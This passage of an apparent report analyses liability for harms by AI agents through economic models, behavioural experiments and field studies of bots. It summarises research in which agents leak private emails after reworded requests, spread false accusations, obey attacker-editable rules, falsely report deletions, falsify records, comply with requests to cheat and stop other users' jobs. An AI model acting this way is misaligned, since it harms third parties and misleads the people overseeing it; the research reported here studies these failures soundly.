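An operator whom victims can't trace pays nothing under either rule. Under strict liability, supervision saves the operator $150 multiplied by the chance of being traced. This saving exceeds the $100 cost of supervision only if that chance is above two thirds. Under negligence, an operator who supervises isn't liable, so supervision saves $200 multiplied by the chance of being traced, and the operator will supervise if that chance is above one half.

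The two-thirds figure applies only to an agent valuable enough to keep running. If the agent is worth $120, an operator under strict liability never supervises it. Running it unsupervised is profitable when the chance of tracing is below 60%. Above that, switching it off costs less than running it with or without supervision.

The threshold under negligence stays lower only if a careless operator pays for every accident, including the quarter that would have happened even with supervision. If a court could identify those accidents, the "but for" test of causation would excuse the operator from paying for them, and the threshold would rise back to two thirds. Shavell assumes that courts usually lack the information to identify them.

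If the chance of tracing harm to the operator is 30%, the expected liability for an unsupervised agent is only $60 a month, so no operator would spend $100 on supervision under either rule. A court could compensate by dividing the damages by the chance of tracing. The operator would then owe $33,333 for $10,000 of harm, and the expected liability would return to $200. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence courts should ordinarily award such extra damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Shavell's survey gives a firm that dumps toxic waste at night as an example of such an injurer.

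This gives operators a reason to be open about who they are. An operator who ran an agent under a reliable identifier would be easier to trace and would owe ordinary damages, while one who hid would owe a multiple. But a court sees only the operators whom victims have found, so it has to guess how many got away. If it thinks the chance of tracing an operator was 10% when it was 30%, it will set damages three times too high. Larger awards also give an operator who is already inclined to hide more reason to do so.

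Finding the operator is also not enough if the victim decides not to sue. Shavell cites estimates that American liability cases cost a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim. In his example, an accident that does $100 of harm is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would cut the chance to 1%. If suing costs the victim $200, nobody sues, so the injurer has no reason to spend the $1. The threat of a lawsuit would have cut the total expected cost from $100 to $4. Many harms by agents, such as the loss of a place in a Pilates class, are likewise too small to be worth suing over, even when the victim knows who the operator is.

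### Operators with little to lose

Now suppose victims always find the operator, but the operator has only $5,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed injurers who can't pay in full for the harm they might do. Such injurers treat a judgment for more than they own as a judgment for what they own, so this operator would treat a $10,000 accident as a $5,000 one.

Under strict liability, supervision now saves the operator only $75 a month, so the operator doesn't supervise. It still runs the agent, because the expected liability of $100 is less than the $120 the agent is worth. Strangers suffer an expected $200 of harm a month and recover half of it. Under negligence, supervision saves exactly what it costs, so even the slightest chance of escaping detection would lead the operator not to supervise.

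| Rule and circumstances | Operator's expected monthly cost without supervision | With supervision | What the operator does with an agent worth $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, certain tracing | $200 | $150 | Switches it off |
| Negligence, certain tracing | $200 | $100 | Supervises it |
| Strict liability, 30% tracing | $60 | $115 | Runs it unsupervised |
| Negligence, 30% tracing | $60 | $100 | Runs it unsupervised |
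| Strict liability, certain tracing, $5,000 in assets | $100 | $125 | Runs it unsupervised |
| Negligence, certain tracing, $5,000 in assets | $100 | $100 | Has no reason to prefer either |

Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability when operators have limited assets, because they gain more by taking care. An operator needs more than $5,000 in assets to have a reason to supervise under negligence, and more than $6,667 under strict liability. Extra damages don't help, because an operator with $5,000 can't lose more than that, even if a court orders it to pay $33,333.

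### Insurance and bonds

People with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. Full cover for the supervised agent would cost $50 a month at a fair price, but an operator with $5,000 would lose only $25 a month on average without insurance. Half the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. In Shavell's model, an injurer who dislikes risk buys cover only above a certain level of wealth, and one who is indifferent to risk never buys it.

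The usual answer to judgment-proof operators, who cannot pay the damages they owe, is to make insurance compulsory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines insurance for developers of the most capable AI, explains that premiums bring expected losses forward and spread them over time. An operator who could not pay $10,000 after an accident may well be able to pay $50 a month before one. The paper reports strong evidence from environmental liability that firms respond to being judgment-proof, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves outcomes.

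The outcome depends largely on whether the insurer can check for supervision. If it can, it will charge $50 with supervision and $200 without. The operator then faces the full cost of the agent, as under strict liability when tracing is certain, and switches it off. An operator whose agent was worth $160 would supervise it instead.

Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance may make operators less careful if the insurer can't check whether they supervise their agents. An operator with $8,000 in assets and an agent worth $210 a month would supervise it if uninsured and strictly liable, because supervision cuts the monthly cost from $160 to $140. With full insurance at a flat price, supervision saves the operator nothing, so the insurer expects none and charges $200 a month. The agent is still worth more than that, so the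 operator runs it unsupervised.

Agents may be easier to check than drivers, because software can record every step it takes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing insurance premiums on an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and the customers exposed to it. Insurers would still need records they could trust, and METR found that OpenAI's test agents had falsified parts of some of their records.

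Insurance also can't fix poor tracing. Insurers pay only the claims that victims bring, so if victims have a 30% chance of tracing the operator, fair premiums would be $60 without supervision and $15 with it. No operator would spend $100 on supervision to save $45 in premiums. A law that required every operator to buy insurance but left victims unable to trace operators would mostly produce cheap policies.

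A bond could help with both problems. The operator would deposit $10,000 with a host or a registry before the agent started work, and a victim who proved harm would be paid from the deposit. The victim would need to know which deposit covered the agent, but not who the operator was. But a bond shuts out people who don't have $10,000, even if they would be willing to pay for the $50 of harm they expect to cause. Shavell makes the same objection to rules that require a minimum level of assets. He also discusses a tax equal to the expected harm, which poorer operators could afford, but somebody would have to estimate that harm in advance.

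### The insurance market in 2026

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the vast majority of the risk from agents currently falls under existing cyber, professional liability and general liability policies that don't mention agents or charge for them, which insurers call "silent coverage". This resembles the bad case in Shavell's model, because a policyholder whose premium doesn't depend on the agent gains nothing from supervising it.

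Insurers may also be too optimistic about how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is weak evidence at most.

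Some insurers have begun to exclude the risk instead. Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A company that notices an exclusion can at least look for separate cover, but a hobbyist may miss it and then have only their own savings to compensate a victim.

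In a survey cited by *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of business leaders said they wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI. The paper argues that large companies could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate to make agents easier to insure.

One obstacle to insurance is that many claims may arrive at once. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) note that many businesses will depend on a few developers' models, so one fault could cause failures in many places. Insurers prefer independent risks, such as house fires in different towns. Weil and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, strict liability for some harms, and wider punitive damages for catastrophes too large to insure. Three of the seven authors work for companies in the Aioi insurance group, which would gain from compulsory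 insurance, though the paper's reasoning about operators who can't pay is much the same as Shavell's.

### Moving the cost up the chain

If the person who does harm can't pay, the law can also make someone with more money pay. Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), compared making only a worker liable with making the business liable too. The choice matters when the worker has too little money to pay a judgment. It hardly matters when the worker can pay any judgment and contracts are cheap to write, because the worker and the business can then shift the cost between themselves.

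Making a business liable for accidents its workers cause produces the right amount of care if the business can cheaply observe how careful they are, because it can then order precautions and dismiss a worker who ignores them. If it can't, it has to reward or punish workers according to whether accidents happen, and a worker with no savings has little to lose. Sykes shows that liability could even reduce care in this case, by lowering wages and so the worker's stake in avoiding an accident. He thinks this effect is usually small, and that liability would at least stop the business from expanding at strangers' expense.

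An AI agent has no money, and its operator can read its logs and limit its permissions. The economic case for making the operator pay is therefore strong, whether or not the agent can commit a legal wrong. The case for also making the company that runs the model liable is less certain. If an operator had only $5,000 to cover a $10,000 loss, the company's liability would put the full $10,000 at stake. The company could then require an approval step or charge reckless customers more, but it couldn't do either for someone who had downloaded a model and ran it at home.

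Gabison and Xian also argue for charging developers on the ground that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Users may be unable to spot a defect in an agent or to fix it. Suppose a developer could add a feature that cost $5 a month per user and reduced risk as much as supervision does. The total cost of the agent would fall from $150 to $55, and an agent worth $120 would be well worth running. A strictly liable developer would add the feature and raise its price by $55, so people would use the agent only when it was worth more than $55 to them.

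Developers object that they can't foresee what users will do. This objection is fair, and it applies to price as well as blame, because a developer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge the careful ones for the careless ones' accidents. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users divide the cost by contract once legislators or courts have settled who is liable. That works for companies with lawyers and assets, but a user with $5,000 who promises to reimburse a developer can pay at most $5,000.

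Kolt cites a compromise in which the operator and developer share liability, since neither fully controls the agent. If each paid half of every loss, supervision would save the operator $75 a month, the same as if the operator owned only $5,000, and the operator would skip it. Shavell shows that splitting strict liability weakens both parties' incentives when they act separately. Under negligence, however, a careless party bears the whole loss if the other was careful. Sharing liability according to fault therefore looks safer than sharing it in fixed proportions.

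Sometimes the host can prevent harm most cheaply, as with the missing permission check in the gym's booking software. But a host that had to pay for all the harm visiting agents did to its users would probably ban them, including useful ones, because the benefits go to the operators. A better rule would make hosts liable to their users only for skipping cheap precautions.

### When two agents meet

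So far the victim could do nothing to prevent the harm. Now suppose the operator is a seller whose agent sometimes persuades another company's purchasing agent to pay for goods it doesn't need, at a loss of $10,000. The buyer could cap its agent's spending for $20 a month. If the seller supervises its agent, the cap reduces the chance of a loss from 0.5% to 0.2%, which saves an expected $30 a month. If the seller doesn't, the cap reduces the chance from 2% to 1.5%. The total cost is lowest when both companies take care, at $140 a month including the remaining losses.

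If the seller must always pay in full, the buyer has no reason to set a cap. Shavell's solution is to deny compensation to a victim who failed to take reasonable care. The buyer then spends $20 to avoid bearing $50 of expected loss, and the seller supervises because it must pay for the remaining losses. Ordinary negligence also works, because the seller supervises to escape liability and the buyer, who bears the remaining losses, sets the cap. Reducing a careless buyer's damages, as English courts do, gives the same result in the model if courts judge care correctly.

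None of these rules controls how often both companies use their agents. Whichever company doesn't bear the remaining losses will use its agent too much. Strict liability is better if the seller's activity matters more, and negligence is better if the buyer's does. Shavell notes that society could control both companies' activity by making injurers pay the state while victims bore their own losses. This would be efficient, but few victims would think it fair.

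### Where the models are weak

The percentages in the example are invented, and nobody has good figures to replace them. Small changes in the percentages can reverse the answer. If supervision cut the monthly chance of harm only to 1.2%, it would prevent $80 of expected harm at a cost of $100, and it would be wasteful for a court to require it. Courts have less to decide under strict liability, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence they must also decide which precautions were worth taking, and Shavell shows that people who fear a court's mistakes tend to take too much care.

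Harm can also be hard to measure. Shavell gives the example of a family photo album destroyed in a fire, which money can't replace, and the same is true of a reputation. If an agent's false post did $10,000 of harm but a court could measure only $4,000 of it, supervision would save the operator $60 under strict liability and $80 under negligence, and neither is enough to induce it to supervise. Shavell suggests adding a fine, paid to the state, so that the injurer bears the whole cost.

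The most doubtful assumption is that operators estimate the risk correctly. MJ Rathbun's operator gives no sign of having estimated it. An operator who believes the monthly chance of harm is 0.2% will expect $20 of liability and see no point in spending $100 on precautions, even if victims can always find the operator and the operator can always pay. Sykes also observes that people are often careless without thinking about being sued.

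Charging such people before an accident should work better than making them pay damages afterwards. A $200 insurance premium, or a higher price from a developer that has to cover its customers' accidents, would affect even an operator who had never thought about the risk. It would help only if the insurer or developer had estimated the risk better than the operator, and they may not have, because they have so few claims to learn from.

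## Experiments on people who delegate and on agents that interact

In the economic models, an operator compares the cost of care with the cost of being sued. People also behave well for other reasons, such as not wanting to think of themselves as dishonest, and those reasons may weaken when a machine does the work. Psychologists have tested whether they do, and have also studied whom observers blame when an agent does harm. Computer scientists have run experiments on the agents to see how they treat people who don't own them and what happens when many agents share a space.

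### Honesty when a machine does the reporting

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a game in which participants could earn more by cheating. Each participant privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so reporting a six after rolling a two earned four extra cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, instructing it in one of three ways.

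| Who reported the rolls | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, using a rule the participant set for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on one of three sets of example reports, chosen by the participant | About 50% |
| A machine with a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

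Only one of the dial's seven settings meant complete accuracy, so its design may explain some of the drop. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, at least for the example sets. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set would do, the most common answer was correct for every set.

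Köbis and colleagues twice found a large increase in cheating when people gave a machine vague instructions. They think people feel less responsible when they set only a goal. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to specify the lie, as they would by writing a rule that turns every two into a six. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions.

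The results were less alarming in a third study, where participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as operators of today's agents mostly do. The 390 participants wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to.

The agents' compliance varied much more than the instructions did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Across this game and a later one about tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. Cheating in the tax game also harmed a third party, because undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, and machines carried out about 60% of the requests for full cheating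 in that game.

Compliance with requests to cheat fell most when the researchers added a line to the participant's instructions saying that the agent must never misreport a roll. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced it less. MJ Rathbun's rule against being an asshole was closer to the general reminder.

These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were a few cents, and the participants who cheated wanted the profit from cheating. That makes the experiments more relevant to Andrew Bird, who asked his agent about moving up a queue, than to someone who wants bugs fixed and gains nothing from an attack on a maintainer. The experiments are also relevant to how operators choose agents, because participants in a further study who could see agents' past reports before picking one preferred the dishonest agents.

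### How observers divide the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a short story in which an AI hacks bank accounts and strangers lose money. About 160 people each read one of three versions, then rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100.

When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference to the ratings.

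Together with the die-roll results, this is worrying because a vague goal makes it easier to ask for something dishonest and also reduces the blame if the dishonesty comes to light. Some of that reduction is fair, because a user who asks an agent to make money has not asked it to commit a crime. But an observer who sees only the instruction can't tell whether the user never imagined hacking or hoped for it and kept quiet.

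Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants then saw the person as the greater cause, even though the act was the same. Adding the developer to the story made participants see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause, so an operator on trial would have good reason to bring up the developer's role.

An AI can't bear legal fault, so jurors have to assign any blame they would put on it to people or companies. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Then they learned that the AI couldn't bear legal fault, and divided the fault again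 among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. In the second, some of that fault moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to show how common the shift is. Any fault that moves to the victim reduces the damages, and in a few states, such as Maryland, it could end the claim.

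The researchers wrote the cases so that the victim's share of the fault might matter. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her public videos, and her husband failed to check whether a kidnapping was real. Jurors would have much less reason to blame a gym customer who merely joined a waiting list. The mock jurors also decided alone, without arguing the case with one another as real jurors do.

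Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full award from any user or deployer who failed to take reasonable care. The jurors rarely changed their findings when they learned about rules of this kind, so adopting one might not distort verdicts much. The rule would help a victim who could find only one of the defendants, but it could also leave a hobbyist who was 10% at fault paying nearly the whole award if the company had gone bankrupt.

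Opinion surveys add little on who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. People may therefore blame an operator and still want the developer to pay.

### Live agents and people who did not own them

In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six live agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that Bird and MJ Rathbun's operator used, with either Claude Opus or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, a shared chat service and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, and the other researchers approached it as outsiders.

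Several outsiders got other people's information. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused a researcher's direct request for a Social Security number (one the team had invented), but sent it when he asked for the whole email that contained it. The people who had written to these mailboxes had no say in the disclosures.

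The agents could damage reputations as well as privacy. One named six researchers in a public post without asking them. Later, a researcher posing as the agent's owner told it to spread a false accusation against an invented person. The agent emailed the accusation to everyone on its mailing list, and worried colleagues soon asked about the message.

Harm also passed from agent to agent. A researcher persuaded one agent to follow a set of rules that the researcher could later edit without the owner knowing. After some edits, the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked. In a separate test, a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The owners paid the bill,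 which was small, though they hadn't asked for the conversation.

Contact between agents sometimes helped. One agent noticed that a researcher was making similar requests of it and a second agent, and warned the second that this looked like manipulation. The second agent, which had already complied once, agreed to refuse such requests.

The agents' reports of success were often false. An outsider asked one agent to delete a confidential email. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so it wiped its own email set-up instead and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. The same agent published a researcher's name and later told the researcher that it had removed the record, though the name was still in the conversation it was working from. An operator who passed on either assurance without checking would have misled the person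 who complained.

Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault in such cases lies with the outsider who made the request, the owner, the software's developers or the company behind the model. The outsider is an obvious candidate, but so is an owner who gives an agent access to a full mailbox and lets strangers talk to it. They argue that current agents cannot reliably tell whom they serve or whom their actions might hurt, and so tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent.

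This study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause them, and didn't record every failed attempt. The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake signs of authority, and another refused to forge an email's sender. The software was also unreliable, and people started most of the agents' actions, so the study is weak evidence of how agents behave when nobody is provoking them.

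### Diffused responsibility in one operator's team

When an operator runs several agents as a team, a danger may go unnoticed because each agent attends only to its own part of the work. Similarly, people are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help too, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, so the researchers could see which goal they failed to meet. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about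 30 times with each of five Claude models.

The share of sepsis cases caught by teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, was 59 percentage points lower than the share the model caught alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points and 1 point for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model makes a safer team, or that a team safe at one task will be safe at another.

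The transcripts suggest that the sepsis teams did worse because they were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous errors, and less likely to fix the ones they found. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure warrants some caution because the researchers had a Claude model label the transcripts and told it how each run had turned out. It had to support each label with a quotation, but knowing the result could still have influenced its labels. The link was also weaker in the news task, where it was consistent for only one model.

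The researchers then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help, nor did making coders refer problems to the manager or review each other's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task, and in the news task for every model but one.

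A company that runs a team of agents can copy this arrangement cheaply, so courts could reasonably come to expect it as part of due care. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and all the agents in a team had the same operator and goals.

### Agents that serve different people

Agents in a shared space usually have different operators, and nobody can appoint a lead over all of them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much this separation worsens results. It compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. In all four settings, the users shared something that couldn't satisfy everybody. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, with team members able to message each other.

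| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible result | 81% | Telling every agent the release manager's priorities |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84% of urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71% | Stricter booking instructions for every agent, which raised the team to 95% |
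| A group order or booking | Met one user's special request about twice as often | About half as often | A check that made agents read their messages before paying |

The single agent had information about what everyone wanted, and strangers would seldom agree to share an agent. The gap therefore shows how much people lose by using separate agents, but it doesn't show that any of those agents acted wrongly.

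In the computing setting, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times, and Opus 5 never did. This interference directly harms another agent's owner, and an operator could have avoided it by choosing a different model. The host could also have prevented it by letting agents stop only their own user's jobs. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall, but that doesn't compensate the person whose job was stopped.

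For other losses, no agent was obviously at fault. As teams in the computing setting grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the user's request had almost always been sent to the agent that would pay, but in a third to a half of runs that agent paid before receiving it. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as one for an early meal because of medication.

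Agents can also interfere with each other because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which nine agents with the same information each chose where to send a request. Groups running Gemini completed 5.0 out of eight jobs, and 7.25 when each agent's prompt contained a different number. Giving all nine the same number had much less effect. A model called Sol also did best with different numbers, while Haiku made the same choice regardless of the prompt. The different numbers seem to have helped by making otherwise identical agents act differently.

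Paliskara and colleagues used AI models to help write the scenarios and to judge whether agents had consent, and did not check those judgements against human ones. The main scores are more trustworthy because software calculated them directly from the logs.

### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these studies includes a real, unsuspecting third party. The outsiders in *Agents of Chaos* were researchers who knew what the agents were, and the patients in the clinic were simulated. Carro and Lagnado's participants learned exactly what the user and the AI had each done, which parties to a lawsuit often dispute.

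The experiments also leave out most of what might make an operator more careful over time, such as complaints, a bad reputation or a letter from a host. Someone who has had to apologise for an agent may well write better instructions next time. But unlike many operators, the researchers watched their agents closely and could step in.

### What a careful operator can foresee and prevent

Anyone who follows the subject can now foresee some of these harms. *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, warned that an agent with a full mailbox may hand over private messages if strangers can write to it, and that agents may falsely report that a task is done. Ordinary people may be more forgiving than specialists, so jurors in a negligence case might excuse an operator whom a specialist would not. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated a user's ability to foresee the hacking at only 42 out of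 100 when the user had asked just for money.

Clearer instructions are worth writing, particularly if they forbid specific acts. But operators can forbid only what they think of, and an outsider may be able to talk the agent out of following an instruction. In the group orders, telling agents not to override each other or pay too early helped somewhat, but the teams still did much worse than the single agent. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, 73% met the request with the block in place, compared with 46% when nothing was changed.

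The clinic's better instructions also went to every agent, which no single operator in a real shared space can arrange. Suppose fifty shops each tell an agent to check the same competitor's prices at midnight. Each agent sends a reasonable number of requests, but together they overload the server. The server will still fail at midnight if one careful shop moves its check to three in the morning.

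The host could prevent the overload by giving each agent a time slot, and the developer could do much the same by making the software pick a random time unless the operator sets one. The shop has a smaller part. It can keep its requests few, follow the host's limits and change the schedule if the host complains. A shop that has done all that is hard to call careless, even though its agent was one of the fifty.

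## Field studies of bots and agents in shared spaces

People who sent programs to other people's websites had informal rules to follow long before AI agents existed. In 1993, when the web was tiny, Martijn Koster ran a server that robots visited regularly. A robot, or crawler, is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked the people who wrote and ran robots to consider the robots' effects on other people's machines.

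An owner should name the robot and include an email address in its requests, so that an annoyed administrator has someone to write to. Requesting one page a minute is much better than one a second, since there is no rush. Owners should test a robot on their own servers first, keep logs, build in a command to suspend it, and not go on holiday while it is running. If someone objects, the robot should stay off their site, and its owner should neither lecture them nor try to bypass their barriers.

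Koster's list roughly covers five of the six duties that operators might owe third parties. It omits repair, probably because early robots mostly read pages, and an overloaded server usually recovers once the robot stops.

In June 1994 most of the robot authors on a mailing list agreed on a way for hosts to tell robots what not to fetch. The host puts a file named robots.txt on its site, listing the addresses that are off limits to particular robots or to all of them. Two lines are enough to ask every robot to stay away. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) states that the convention was "not enforced by anybody". The IETF (2022), which publishes technical standards for the internet, later issued a formal version, but following it is still voluntary.

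Ignoring the file carried informal penalties. A programming guide from O'Reilly compared it to a "Do Not Disturb" sign and warned that people who ignored it might be locked out, or that angry complaints might reach their boss or system administrator. The threat of complaints worked best on people who ran robots from a university's or employer's computer.

### Who reads robots.txt now

TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses publishers' content, counts requests to pages that robots.txt forbids. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests were for such pages in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier level. Digiday reported that the share had reached 30% by the last quarter of the year.

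PPC Land (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified had reached forbidden pages on European sites. Page fetchers load pages in response to a user's question to a chatbot. The earlier 30% figure was a share of all AI bots' requests, while the 15% covers one type of bot in one region, so the difference doesn't mean that compliance improved.

TollBit's figures also need some care because the company earns money from publishers' worries about bots, and because its count depends on how many sites have written a ban. A bot that always ignores robots.txt will break more rules each year if more sites forbid it, while behaving the same way. A new bot that few sites have named will have few violations counted, even if it ignores robots.txt too. Only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data ban Anthropic's page fetcher, compared with 26% in North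 America.

The companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user starts the visit. OpenAI says in its documentation that the file "may not apply" to its page fetcher because a user starts each visit, and Perplexity takes the same position. Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all its bots respect it.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested several of these services on websites they controlled. They put a unique code on each page so they could match every answer to the visit behind it. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers never saw OpenAI's fetcher request the file, and they could not attribute any such request to xAI. The test sites allowed every robot to visit every page, so the results show which services consult the file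 but not whether they would obey a ban.

None of the three companies' fetchers waited the requested ten seconds before trying again. xAI's fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question. Its requests came from more than a thousand networks. When Chen and colleagues set up an endless chain of redirects, xAI's fetcher made 57 to 77 requests before stopping.

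The argument that a user started the visit is reasonable when one person wants one page, since that person could have opened it in a browser. But Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also used a page fetched for one customer to answer another's question. This reduces the host's traffic somewhat, but it makes the fetcher look less like one person's browser. The user also doesn't control how many requests the fetcher sends or whether it waits, so only the developer of this kind of agent can do most of what Koster asked.

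Writing stricter rules may not help hosts much. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that bots comply less with stricter instructions. Some hosts have therefore turned to blocking. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Since September, it has blocked agents by default on pages with ads, for domains new to its service. It can also withdraw a bot's trusted status across its whole network.

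### Agents that look like people

A host can apply its rules only to visitors it recognises. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agent products. For 21 of them, it found no documented default practice of telling users or outsiders that they were dealing with an AI. Seven products published stable labels and address ranges that a website could check. Six used browser-like labels and home or local internet addresses, which make their traffic look human.

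The documents contained just as little information about safety. The developers of 25 products had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The index measures what companies publish, and a product may behave better than its documentation suggests, but a careful operator choosing between agents has little other information to use.

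Hosts can sometimes recognise an agent from its behaviour. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They ran each of seven browsing agents through it 1,000 times and had 56 students do the same tasks. The agents typed, scrolled and used the mouse differently from the students. Some pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. A program trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

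The seven agents were not trying to hide, and future ones may move the mouse more like people do. Spotting an agent this way also doesn't reveal who runs it. Still, the result shows how much agent traffic published figures could miss. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by HUMAN Security that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. The growth is surely real, but one security company can count only the traffic it sees and recognises, and better detection would also raise its count.

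### Wikipedia's licence for bots

Since 2002, Wikipedia has had bots, which are programs that edit without a person deciding on each change. Its English edition has the best-developed rules for them. Wikipedia's bot policy compares approval to a driving licence, because operators need it even if their bots work well, and it doesn't entitle them to cause harm.

The would-be operator must be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do. They open a separate account for the bot, normally with "Bot" in its name, and identify their own account prominently on the bot's page. They then file a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast.

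Other editors comment on the request, and the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial. On Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an editor complained that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Another replied that trials typically stopped at 50 or 100 edits. The operator has to check the trial edits and fix any mistakes. If all goes well, the group approves only that task, and a new task usually needs a new request.

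After approval, the operator remains responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage it causes. The operator must also answer questions promptly and civilly, and may not have the bot answer them. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond to comments itself, would have broken this rule. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use. Administrators can block a bot if it has no such button or the matter is urgent, and they can block an unapproved bot without warning.

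The policy also bars unsupervised bots from most work that needs judgement. Even correcting spelling is normally prohibited, because a bot can't reliably tell a mistake from an unusual name or a quotation. Exceptions include removing vandalism, where editors have agreed to tolerate some errors.

### Did the bots fight?

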